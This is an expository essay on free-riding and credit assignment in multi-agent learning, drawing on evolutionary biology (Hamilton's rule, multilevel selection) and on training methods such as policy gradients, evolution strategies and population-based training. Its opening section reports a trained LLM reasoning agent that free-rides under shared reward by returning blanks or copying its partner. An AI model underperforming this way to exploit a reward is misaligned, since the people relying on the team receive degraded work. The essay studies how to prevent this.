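The lazy agent problem has reappeared in multi-agent LLM systems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures. The most detailed case comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies ReMA. In ReMA, one agent plans and monitors while another carries out the reasoning. The two agents take alternating turns and receive the same advantage.

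After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planner's output. To measure this, the researchers hid each step from the model and recorded how much its next step changed. Both agents' steps influenced the next step before training, but the reasoning agent's had much less influence afterwards. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6%.

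Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a normalisation in ReMA, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. Each turn counts for one half in a successful two-turn exchange, but only one sixth in an equally successful six-turn one. Conversations with a lazy partner tend to be short, so training reinforces their turns more strongly. When a short conversation fails, the division should also penalise its turns more strongly, since it puts a larger weight on a negative advantage, although Zhang and colleagues hold that it spares short failures. The bias towards laziness should therefore depend on successful attempts contributing most of the update, as they may in a model that already solves three quarters of the problems.

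Removing the division helped but didn't eliminate the laziness. The full method also rewards steps according to their measured influence on what follows, averaged over similar steps in other attempts, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, accuracy rose to 78.4%. Influence is only a proxy for contribution, though, because a persuasive mistake also changes what the next agent does.

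### Mean, best or weakest member

A shared reward also requires choosing how to score a team. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared three options. Four agents collected food in a room of 16 by 16 tiles for 100 time steps and could hand food to one another. Every agent then received the same score, which was the average, the highest or the lowest of the four amounts collected.

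A genetic algorithm evolved 100 agents for 50,000 generations, with 40 repeats of each condition. In some runs each team was four clones of one agent, and in others it was four agents drawn at random from the population. Cloned teams scored by their average or their weakest member collected the most food. The difference in food collected between those two was not significant at the study's threshold of *p* < 0.001, but they differed in how evenly members shared the work. Cloned teams scored by their weakest member shared the collecting almost equally, while in teams scored by their best member, one agent did most of it.

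The researchers call the cloned condition group-level selection and the mixed one inclusive fitness. In our accounting, selection acts only between teams in both conditions, because teammates always score the same. The conditions differ in assortment. Clones have identical genomes, so all the inherited variation lies between teams, compared with about a quarter in random teams of four. In a cloned team, an agent's genes affect the team's score through all four members instead of one, which gives selection a much clearer signal.

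They repeated the comparison in a smaller room of 8 by 8 tiles using Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each situation. They compared a single policy that chose among all 256 combinations of the four agents' moves with a separate policy for each agent. The single policy did better under all three scores, and it again did better when the team was scored by its average or weakest member than by its best member. The single policy's advantage here may come from planning the moves jointly rather than from sharing credit, since one controller can keep the agents out of each other's way.

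Agents didn't keep their own scores in any condition, so the experiment compares kinds of shared reward and can't show whether sharing beats individual reward. It does show that the choice of team score matters, and the pot game suggests why. In a team of four cooperators, each member gets 4 points. In a team of three cooperators and one free rider, each cooperator gets 3.25 and the free rider gets 4.25, for an average of 3.5. Scoring by the average or the weakest member therefore favours the fully cooperative team, while scoring by the best member favours the team with a free rider.

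## Does running every agent from the same network make the team the unit of selection?

The members of a group of clones inherit the same genes, so selection can act only between groups. The cells of an animal's body are such a group, because they descend from one fertilised egg and are genetically identical apart from new mutations. The cloned teams that Schossau and colleagues evolved had the same property. Parameter sharing doesn't necessarily make the team the unit of selection, even though all the agents run on the same weights. If the agents have individual rewards, training can still spread free-riding through the shared network, leaving every agent that uses it worse off.

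### Varying actions and varying weights

A learning algorithm has to try out variations to find better ones. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of doing so. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, keep the weights fixed during an episode and vary the actions by drawing each one at random from the policy's probabilities. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, run an episode with each altered copy, and then move the original weights towards the alterations that scored well.

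In a team that shares a network, a policy-gradient method draws each agent's action separately, so one agent may cooperate while its teammate holds back. If an evolution strategy gives all four agents the same altered copy, their cooperation rates rise or fall together. To see why this matters, let *p* be one agent's probability of cooperating in the pot game and *q* the probability for each of its three teammates. The agent's expected payoff is

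2 − 0.25*p* + 2.25*q*

Suppose the shared policy cooperates half the time, so *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and everyone expects 3 points. The effect of more cooperation depends on what varies and whose payoff counts:

| What varies | Score | Effect per unit of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's action | Its own payoff | −0.25 |
| One agent's action | The team's average payoff | +0.5 |
| The weights of all four agents | Average payoff (the same as each agent's expected payoff) | +2 |

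The values in the last two rows differ only in size. One agent's cooperation raises the team's average by 0.5, and four agents changing together raise it by four times as much. A larger step size would make up the difference, so varying actions and varying weights push the policy in the same direction when reward is shared. With individual reward, they push it in opposite directions.

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove the general result behind the first row. When agents share a network and have individual rewards, the expected policy-gradient update is the same as if the algorithm picked one agent at random and improved that agent's reward while the others kept the old policy. In the pot game, the update therefore depends on the −0.25 and not on the 2.25. But all four agents then adopt the new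 policy, so the update that lowers cooperation from 0.500 to 0.479 also lowers each agent's expected payoff by about 0.04 points, even though it would have raised the payoff of an agent changing alone.

Such training can settle only where no agent would gain by changing its policy alone, which Vadori and colleagues call a shared equilibrium. They prove that successive improvements get close to a shared equilibrium in finitely many steps if each improvement is large enough and also raises some bounded measure of skill. The pot game meets this condition if we count the rate of not cooperating as the skill. Its only shared equilibrium is a policy that never cooperates, which gives each of the four agents 2 points when they could all have had 4.

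Under both evolution strategies and policy-gradient methods, an agent that happens to hold back earns 1 point more than its cooperating teammates. Evolution strategies credit the score to the weights, which all teammates share, so the extra point gives free-riding no advantage within the team. Clones in nature can likewise differ by luck without passing the difference on. A policy-gradient method credits the score to the action, so it learns from the random differences between teammates. In this sense, a team trained this way has heritable variation within it even though its members have identical weights.

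Using an evolution strategy does not by itself make the team the unit of selection. If the strategy gave the altered copy to one agent and left its teammates on the original weights, the effect of cooperation on that agent's score would again be −0.25. Varying weights can also require more data. Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard gradient-based method to match it on most of the Atari video games they tried. But the noise in their estimates did not grow with the length of an episode, whereas it does grow when a method varies every action. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) applies a version of the approach to policies that are already competent.

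### Hamilton's rule for a shared policy

We can also explain the −0.25 by how much of the variation in cooperation lies between teams. Call the between-team share *R*. As we saw earlier, it is a quarter in teams of four whose members choose independently. Under individual reward, payoff rises by 2 per unit of cooperation between teams and falls by 1 within them, so the overall effect is

2*R* − (1 − *R*) = 3*R* − 1

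This gives −0.25 when *R* is a quarter and +2 when all the variance lies between teams. Cooperation spreads only if *R* is more than a third.

This is a form of Hamilton's rule, which states that helping spreads if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of helper and helped, exceeds the cost. Lehtonen shows that the share of variance between groups is a measure of relatedness that counts each individual as a member of the group it helps. In the pot game, a cooperator gives up 1 point and adds 3, so the rule is 3*R* > 1. Because an agent is fully related to itself, *R* can't average less than 1/*n* in teams of *n* unrelated agents. In teams of two, that minimum is one half, so cooperation spreads even if teammates are unrelated, because a cooperator gets back 1.5 of the 3 points it adds, which is more than the 1 point it gives up.

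The more familiar measure, *r*, leaves out the agent itself. Here it is the correlation between teammates' actions. For teams of equal size, Lehtonen gives the conversion

*R* = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

so a third for *R* corresponds to a ninth for *r*. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold if we use the net cost to the cooperator, 0.25, and the total benefit to its teammates, 2.25.

Four copies of one network have identical weights, but if each samples its actions independently, their actions are uncorrelated and *r* is zero. The program could instead use a single random draw for all four agents in some episodes, so that either all of them cooperate or none do. The correlation *r* then equals the fraction of such episodes. If that fraction is more than one in nine, cooperation starts to spread under individual reward, even though the network and the payoffs are the same. In a population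 of different networks, a program could also raise *r* by putting similar agents on the same team.

A correlation caused by what the agents observe doesn't have this effect. Suppose all four see the same signal, and the policy cooperates 90% of the time when the signal is green and 10% when it is red. If the signals are equally common, pooling all the episodes gives an *R* of 0.73, far above a third. But the expected update depends on how an action compares with the alternatives in the same situation, and the agents still choose independently given the signal. Training therefore reduces cooperation under both signals. To apply Hamilton's rule to a training run, we have to measure relatedness separately in each situation.

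### Cooperation without relatedness

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on one shared network with individual rewards. The agents stood on a grid and repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. Defecting earned an agent *D* more points than cooperating, whatever its neighbour did, and lowered the neighbour's payoff by 1 + *D*. If variation had come only from changes to the shared weights, cooperation would have scored higher at every value of *D*, because a network that always cooperates earns 1 point per game and one that always defects earns 0.

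Cooperation fell as *D* rose and as the agents explored more, that is, chose more of their actions at random. With *D* at 0.25, cooperation was fairly high when the agents explored little and declined steadily as exploration increased. These results are averages over 30 runs, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the decline.

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse mainly to the shared network's failure to distinguish cooperative from uncooperative situations. When they gave the network information on both how much the agents were exploring and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer declined with exploration, so incentives are not the whole explanation. They also split the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, and report that this made cooperation more robust. But agents split this way cooperated much less to begin with, and the threshold for collapse was 55%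 cooperation with one network and 15% with ten. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that sharing less would produce more cooperation.

The cooperation that did occur doesn't show that selection acted on groups either. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that learn separately from their own rewards. It proves that defecting is the only stable best response in a one-off game like ours, where four players share a pot that triples contributions. In a two-player version, however, agents that explore too little can get stuck cooperating most of the time because their estimates of what each action earns are biased. When the benefit of cooperating is four times the cost, this can happen only if fewer than half of their choices are exploratory.

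Cooperation can also be in an agent's own interest if the game continues. Suppose the pot triples contributions in good conditions but multiplies them by only 1.5 in bad ones. Each defector raises the chance that good conditions turn bad, and only full cooperation restores them. Always cooperating is then stable in a group of four, by Geng and colleagues' formula, if agents value the next round's reward more than two thirds as much as the current round's. Weng and Lee's agents gave future rewards almost full weight and could see their neighbours' last moves, so some of their cooperation may have been self-interested in this way.

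### Adding relatedness to the reward

A designer can also change the reward instead of the variation. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a list of made-up genes that affected only its reward. The similarity *h* of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by *h*. In the pot game, if every pair of teammates had the same similarity, the reward for cooperating would be −0.25 + 2.25*h*, which is positive when *h* is above a ninth. We found the same threshold for *r*, although *h* is a weight in the reward and *r* is a correlation between actions.

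Their first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents used Q-learning and estimated each action's value separately for each opponent. In every round, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against all the others. An agent learned to cooperate with an opponent when *h* exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If the cost is 40% of the benefit, for example, the rule predicts cooperation between agents that share at least three of their six genes. Without the added payoffs, all the agents defected.

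The close agreement with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, because the agents maximised their immediate reward and the reward formula makes cooperating worthwhile exactly when the rule holds. The experiment therefore shows that the agents learned the behaviour that gave them the most reward. It doesn't test whether relatedness would arise during training if a designer didn't specify it.

The results of the second experiment depended more on the network. Each of the eight gene lists was shared by eight agents, and agents had nine connections on average. The agents couldn't tell opponents apart, so each had to use a single strategy for all of them. Cooperation was more common when agents were connected mostly to others with the same list, and when the benefit of cooperating was large relative to the cost.

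The average similarity between connected agents helps explain this. If agents are connected without regard to their gene lists, it is 0.49, so by Hamilton's rule selection should favor cooperation when the benefit is at least about twice the cost. If each agent is connected to all seven others that share its list and to two outsiders, the average is 0.87, and a benefit about 15% above the cost is enough. Rosseau and colleagues also found some cooperation in these networks without the added payoffs, which the rule doesn't explain.

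If agents share all their weights, setting *h* to 1 for every teammate would turn each agent's individual reward into the team's total. Sharing weights doesn't change the reward this way by itself.

### When is a group a single adapted agent?

Even if all selection is between groups, a group may not behave as though it were designed to succeed. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, therefore distinguish group selection, a change in how common traits are, from group adaptation, the shaping of a group's behaviour towards maximum group fitness. A group is optimal if no possible behaviour would give it higher fitness. Gardner and Grafen consider it justified to treat a group as a single agent maximising its fitness if six links hold between selection and optimality.

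| Link | Clones | Equal expected fitness within each group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups are optimal, no trait changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. If all groups fall equally short, no trait changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant can spread | Yes | No | No |
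| 5. If groups differ, traits change according to their covariance with group fitness | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. If no trait changes and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

The pot game with individual reward belongs in the last column. A population of full cooperators is optimal and earns each member 4 points, but a single free rider would earn 4.25 and spread, so the second link fails.

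The fourth link can fail even when group members have equal fitness, because an improvement may require several members to change at once. Suppose the pot yields its 12 points only if all four agents contribute, and none currently does. Under shared reward, one agent that starts contributing lowers everyone's score from 2 to 1.75, so training discourages it. An altered network that makes all four contribute raises the score to 4, but the alteration has to be large. A network that contributes at random beats one that never contributes only if it does so more than about 69% of the time, so an evolution strategy that tries only small changes would also get stuck.

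Gardner and Grafen treat clones as the best case for group adaptation, but Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, argue that this depends on whether we count only actual genetic differences or also possible ones. Clones have no actual genetic differences for selection to act on. But when some clone-mates do better than others, selection would act on any genetic difference that arose between them. If we count possible differences, clones satisfy the first and third links only if they also have equal fitness. The same issue arises in training when agents share a network but receive individual rewards. Their weights never differ, but their rewards do, and those rewards can favour some of the different behaviours that random sampling produces.

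Okasha and Paternotte also doubt that the fourth link fails only for groups, since an improvement in a single animal may need several mutations at once. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, suggest introducing whole variant groups instead of variant individuals, which they expect to restore the missing links for groups whose members have equal fitness.

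Twyman and Gardner mainly study insect colonies in which one queen reproduces and the workers are sterile. Gardner and Grafen's original model didn't cover such colonies because it treated all members as interchangeable. Twyman and Gardner prove that all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes matter, however, the queen must be at least slightly related to the workers. Otherwise a gene that makes workers more useful can't reach the next generation, because only the queen leaves offspring. If workers can also reproduce, or if there are several queens, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. The few species that strictly meet these conditions are mainly some ants and stingless bees.

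If we treat sampled actions as the variants in policy-gradient training and altered weights as the variants in evolution strategies, the common ways of training a shared network compare as follows:

| Training method | Rewards within a team | Links that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, individual reward | Differ | None guaranteed |
| Policy gradient, shared reward | Equal | All except 4 and 6 |
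| Evolution strategy, same altered copy for the whole team, scored by the team's total | One score for the team | All six, if the alterations can be large enough |

The shared-advantage methods of Jha and colleagues and of Zarov and colleagues belong in the middle row. Difference rewards don't fit the table neatly, because they vary within a team but produce the same expected update as a shared reward. Equal rewards are therefore sufficient but not necessary for training to follow the team's score.

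The team's total matters in the last row because agents with the same weights can still play different roles. Suppose the network can tell which position each agent occupies, and the evolution strategy uses only the payoff of the agent in position one. The best weights then make that agent hold back while the other three contribute. Its payoff rises from 4 to 4.25 and the team's total falls from 16 to 14, even though all the variation lies between teams.

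Twyman and Gardner's condition on relatedness also has a counterpart in teams with separate networks. When developers train only the agent that gives orders, as with Kimi K2.5, the team resembles a colony under the queen's control. The trained agent can learn to use its subordinates better, but the subordinates can't improve. If they learned during a task and the program then restored their old weights, the team might score higher on that task, but later teams wouldn't inherit what they had learned.

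## What does population-based training select for?

In population-based training, each agent has its own network, and a program selects which networks to copy. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method for tuning agents and other networks individually. The method doesn't specify how to choose which agents on a team to copy. The program could copy agents that earn more reward than their teammates or agents whose team does well, and these two criteria can favour opposite behaviour.

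### Three settings in the loop

With teams, the loop has five steps:

1. The program draws a team from the population.
2. The team plays an episode.
3. A learning algorithm updates each player's weights using the rewards from that episode.
4. The program adds the result to each player's running score.
5. Once the scores are reliable enough, the program overwrites some low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, and slightly alters the copies' settings, such as their learning rates.

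The first four steps repeat many times before each copying event. The comparison in the last step can be a binary tournament, which compares an agent with one other agent, or truncation selection, which replaces the bottom of the ranking with copies from the top. Both methods are greedy because they favor agents that perform better at the time of copying. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of a run, and that networks tuned by greedy copying end up performing worse than those trained on such a schedule.

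Three settings determine the level at which copying selects: whose score counts, whether the program copies single agents or whole teams, and how it forms the next teams. The table starts from teams A and B of the running example and leaves out learning and mutation. Each agent in it stands for a large number of copies.

| Score used for copying | What the program copies | How it forms the next teams | Cooperators' share after one copying event | Share in the long run |
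|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Single agents | At random | 0.479 | 0 |
| Own payoff | Single agents | Like with like | 0.479 | 1 |
| Team's average | Single agents | At random | 0.542 | 1 |
| Team's average | Whole teams | Unchanged | 0.542 | 0.75 |

Cooperation can survive when the program scores agents by their own payoffs if it then puts cooperators together, because their teams earn the most. Copying whole teams doesn't lead to full cooperation, because the program keeps copying team A, including its free rider, until the population contains only copies of that team. Forming new teams at random produces some teams of four cooperators, which earn even more.

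### Two senses of multilevel selection

Biologists distinguish two kinds of multilevel selection by how they measure a group's fitness. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, gives the usual definitions. In multilevel selection 1, a group's fitness is the number of offspring individuals its members produce, while in multilevel selection 2 it is the number of offspring groups. The philosopher Samir Okasha holds that these are different processes, and that single cells evolved into multicellular organisms through a shift from the first to the second.

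Bourrat replies that counting the groups a group leaves and counting the members it leaves are two views of one process. A group consists of its members, so a group that leaves more groups in the long run will also leave more members. The two counts can differ permanently only if groups can grow without limit and smaller groups are no worse at producing new groups.

In a training run with teams of fixed size, the counts can't diverge, because copying a team of four means copying four agents. That is why the last two rows of the table agree after one copying event. But those rows end at 1 and 0.75, because the programmer's choice of what to copy still affects what the next teams inherit. Copying whole teams passes on their composition, while copying agents and mixing them passes on only the agents. Bourrat's argument concerns how to measure fitness, and Bourrat too thinks the distinction has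 practical uses.

### Evolving what agents care about

Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried several of these settings with agents that also learned (*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, 2019). They trained 50 agents, which played in teams of five in 500 parallel copies of a game. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that quickly pick every apple leave the field bare.

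Each agent had a policy network that learned from rewards. In some conditions, it also had a small reward network, which turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. A reward network could, for example, reward an agent for its teammates' apples. The reward networks changed only through copying and mutation, not through learning.

| Reward network | How teams formed | Score used to copy reward networks | Team's total reward |
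|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | – | The same |
| One per agent | At random | Agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Agent's own return | Very high in both |
| One shared by the team | At random | Team's total return | As high as with cooperators together |

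A team in Harvest gets a total of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. To put cooperators together, the program ranked agents by a measure the researchers supplied. In Cleanup, this was the time an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest, how far the agent's return fell below the average. Real systems rarely have such a reliable signal, so the shared reward network is the more useful result.

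Like cloning a team, sharing a reward network works because it leaves the networks varying only between teams. The policies form a separate population and need their own analysis. The program copied them according to each agent's own return, so selection among policies could still favour agents that outdid their teammates.

The shared condition gave all five players the same reward network and also scored networks by the team's total return. The sharing probably mattered more than the scoring. If all five players have the same network and sit in random positions, one player's return is on average a fifth of the total, so scoring the network by that player alone would favour the same networks, with more noise.

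Wang and colleagues point out that their method isn't standard multilevel selection, because policies constantly switch reward networks, so no lasting group of agents succeeds or fails together. They compare the reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the people who follow it. They also assume that agents know one another's rewards exactly.

### When learning outruns copying

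In the pot game, putting cooperators together was enough for cooperation to spread. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, doing so had no effect without a reward network, probably because the agents learned from their own rewards between copying events.

The Price equation can represent both processes. Frank describes a nested version in which a number of updates, *K*, take place inside each group for every round of selection between groups. For population-based training, with fitness scaled to an average of 1, the change over one full cycle is

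Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₖ)]

Here *z* is an agent's trait at the start of the cycle, each *δ* is the change that one gradient update makes to it, up to update *K*, and *w* is the agent's number of copies at the end. If mutation alters the trait, it adds one more change inside the brackets. Everything the agents learn therefore appears in the transmission term. Each *δ* has its own explanation in terms of rewards between and within teams, which an account of the copying events alone would miss.

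The two loops can conflict. Suppose there are two teams whose agents have separate networks. Every agent cooperates 75% of the time in one team and 25% of the time in the other. The program copies agents in proportion to their team's average payoff, so the outer loop favours the group. But the agents learn from individual reward, with the same step size of 1/3 as before.

| Gradient updates per copying event | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change in cooperation |
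|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 |
| 1 | +0.042 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| 3 | +0.043 | −0.047 | −0.005 |
| 10 | +0.041 | −0.159 | −0.118 |
| 100 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

Three updates are enough to cancel the gain from one copying event. After a hundred, the selection term has vanished too, because both teams have almost stopped cooperating and their scores no longer differ. Real updates usually change a policy far less than these do, but there are far more of them. Wang and colleagues let an agent play 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before its score could count for copying. At their batch size, that is roughly 1,250 gradient updates.

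By copying the weights agents had at the start of the cycle, a designer could stop them from passing on what they learn during it. Frank calls this nonheritable learning. In the example with ten updates, cooperation would then rise by 0.041, because only the selection term would remain. With a hundred updates, cooperation would hardly change, because the scores would provide no basis for selection.

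Learning can also help selection when agents don't pass on what they learn. In Frank's example, simplified from a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, strings have 20 digits, each 0 or 1, and only one string succeeds. A random string has about a one in a million chance of being right, and a near miss scores no better than any other failure. If each string can try random changes during its life, strings close to the correct one succeed more often and leave more copies, even though they pass on only their original digits.

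Reward networks avoid the conflict because the outer loop selects the rewards that the inner loop trains on. Suppose a reward network adds a quarter of each teammate's payoff to an agent's own. That is more than the one-ninth needed to make cooperating worthwhile in the pot game, so after a hundred updates the members of a team that shares this network cooperate almost always and earn about 4 points each. Members of a team whose reward network adds nothing earn about 2 each. If the two networks start out equally common, one copying event raises the first network's share from one half to two thirds. Here more learning strengthens selection for cooperation, because it widens the gap between the teams' payoffs.

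The same arithmetic explains the other conditions. When agents have their own reward networks and meet at random, those with generous networks learn to cooperate and the others free-ride on them. Training copies the agents with the highest individual returns, so the generous networks are removed. Sorting agents so that cooperators meet each other reverses this. Without reward networks, every agent learns not to cooperate, so there are no cooperators to sort.

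Rosseau and colleagues' later work also changes the reward, but it uses a formula fixed in advance, so it needs no outer loop. Evolving the reward is useful because the right formula can depend on the task. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues found that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. The networks that evolved in Harvest were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to stop one another from picking too much.

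### Clones and strangers

Waibel, Keller and Floreano had already varied team composition and scoring separately in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009). They used a genetic algorithm to evolve simulated robots that did not learn during their lives, so there was no inner loop. Each population had 100 teams of ten robots. A team consisted either of ten clones or of ten robots that were no more closely related than any others in the population. The program chose parents either by their own scores or by their team's total. Each combination of team composition and scoring had 20 runs of 300 generations.

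The robots collected tokens. A robot could move a small token alone and earned 1 point for doing so. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned every robot on the team 1 point, including robots that hadn't helped.

| Tokens in the arena | Best teams | Worst teams |
|---|---|---|
| Six small | Mixed, selected individually | Mixed, selected by team |
| Four large | Cloned, under either kind of selection | Mixed, under either kind of selection |
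| Six small and four large | Cloned, under either kind of selection | Mixed, under either kind of selection |

With large tokens only, the best cloned teams scored up to 70% higher than the mixed ones. The mixed teams' lead with small tokens came from testing ten times as many different genomes. That lead disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and the same number of trials for each.

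For cloned teams, the choice between individual and team selection made no significant difference on any task. The program picked parents with a probability proportional to score, so a team's chance of being picked was the sum of its members' chances. This argument doesn't apply to truncation selection, which could favour a genome that produces one outstanding robot and nine poor ones. But the researchers again found no difference when they used truncation selection, choosing parents from the top 30%.

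Team selection changed how teams of unrelated robots behaved. When both kinds of token were present, these teams collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, while individually selected mixed teams did the reverse. But the two groups' total scores were about the same. A team's score gives little information about any one of its ten different robots, so good genomes in poor teams were lost and bad genomes in good teams survived. Selecting on the team's score can therefore favour the right behaviour but be too inefficient to produce good teams.

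The most direct evidence comes from a run in which only the division of the points changed. For the first 300 generations, a large token earned 5 points for each of the two robots that carried it, and the mixed teams, selected individually, learned to collect mostly large tokens. The researchers then divided the same 10 points equally among all ten team members, so a robot no longer had to carry a large token to benefit from it. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a larger proportion of the small tokens than of the large ones, and their total scores had fallen.

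Sharing a reward had the opposite effect in the pot game, where everyone in a team received the same score. Here the team shared the points for large tokens but not those for small ones. A robot could therefore gain an advantage within its team by taking its share of the points its teammates earned from large tokens and keeping all the points it earned from small ones.

### Copying between language models

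Researchers have since run similar loops with language models, which pass on strategies as text or code. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents repeatedly chose how much to give one another. In each of ten generations, the top half survived and gave advice to the newcomers that replaced the rest. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

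Those differences may not come from selection. A model asked to write a new strategy may tend to write a more generous or a more selfish one than its predecessors did, regardless of which ones survived. In the Price equation, this bias belongs to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule out such a bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a neutral condition, without selection, so that any steady trend must come from the rewriting. Population-based training would benefit from a similar control run that copies agents at random but otherwise trains them as usual.

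In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, telling them to be either selfish or collective-minded. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of peers with higher individual payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low.

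One of the games was a pot game that doubled contributions. A contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of 4, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The share of variation that lay between random groups also fell, from 1/4 to 1/64. Both changes made the larger groups much worse for cooperation.

Willis and colleagues had each agent play only four games per generation, so that lucky groupings would still affect its score. They describe this luck as the signal on which multilevel selection acts. That seems doubtful, because luck puts both cooperators and free riders in good groups. Their rule makes the chance of copying almost proportional to the difference in payoffs, so playing more games would reduce the noise without changing the average covariance between payoff and cooperation.

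### Choosing partners requires differences

Agents that can leave bad partners can produce assortment themselves. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out when this makes cooperation worthwhile for agents that learn by policy gradient. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. An agent keeps its partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

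Take an episode of two rounds. Let *μ* be the average probability of cooperating in the population and *V* the variance of that probability between agents. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability *μ* on average. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and the partners it keeps are more cooperative than average. Its second-round partner cooperates with an average probability of *μ* + *V*. Cooperating in the first round therefore brings in an extra *bV* later, while cooperating in both rounds costs 2*c*. The learning algorithm raises cooperation, on average, only if

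*bV* > 2*c*

If all agents have the same policy, *V* is zero and it makes no difference whom an agent plays with. The variance of a probability can't exceed a quarter, so *b* has to be more than 8 times *c* in a two-round episode. Longer episodes relax this condition because a good partnership benefits the agents for longer.

With two rounds, the gain is still *bV* if the rule is reversed so that partners stay together only when both defected, because cooperating then helps an agent escape from a defector. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the gain is zero and the population learns to defect.

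Learning can create the variation. Each update depends on which actions and partners an agent happened to draw, so agents that start identical drift apart, and a higher learning rate speeds this up. In simulations of 1,000 agents that all began by cooperating half the time, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of steady cooperators. Another simulation used a *b* of 3 and a *c* of 0.1, for which *V* has to exceed 0.067. The starting variance was only 0.05, yet a cooperative cluster formed beside a defecting one, probably because noisy updates added enough variance.

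Population-based training works against this because each time it overwrites an agent, it replaces a distinct policy with a duplicate. A developer who relies on partner choice would have to copy agents rarely or protect variety in some other way. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), which builds teams of three from a pool of language-model agents, deals with a related problem. Always picking the three best agents for a task would give them all the experience and make the pool less varied. The system therefore picks the best performer for only one place and fills the other two using rules that ensure every agent gets work from time to time.

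### Competing with similar teams

Sorting cooperators into the same teams helps them only if those teams compete with less cooperative ones. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen modelled groups arranged in a circle. Free riders reproduce faster than cooperators within a group, but cooperative groups reproduce faster than less cooperative ones, and some individuals move to neighbouring groups. In one version of the model, a new copy of a group can replace any group in the circle, while in the other it nearly always replaces a neighbour.

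Neighbouring groups tend to resemble each other because they descend from the same groups and exchange members. With local replacement, a cooperative group therefore competes mostly with other cooperative groups, which cancels part of its advantage.

The conditions for cooperation become simple if we write them in terms of *R*, the measure of relatedness that counts an individual as a member of its own group. Let *c* be the cost to a cooperator in competition within its group, and let *b* be the gain in group payoff when everyone cooperates rather than no one. If there are many groups, selection is weak, and an individual is as likely to die through competition within its group as through the replacement of its whole group, cooperation spreads when

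*b*/*c* > (1 − *R*) / *R* with global replacement

*b*/*c* > (1 − *R*) / (*R* − *r*₁) with local replacement

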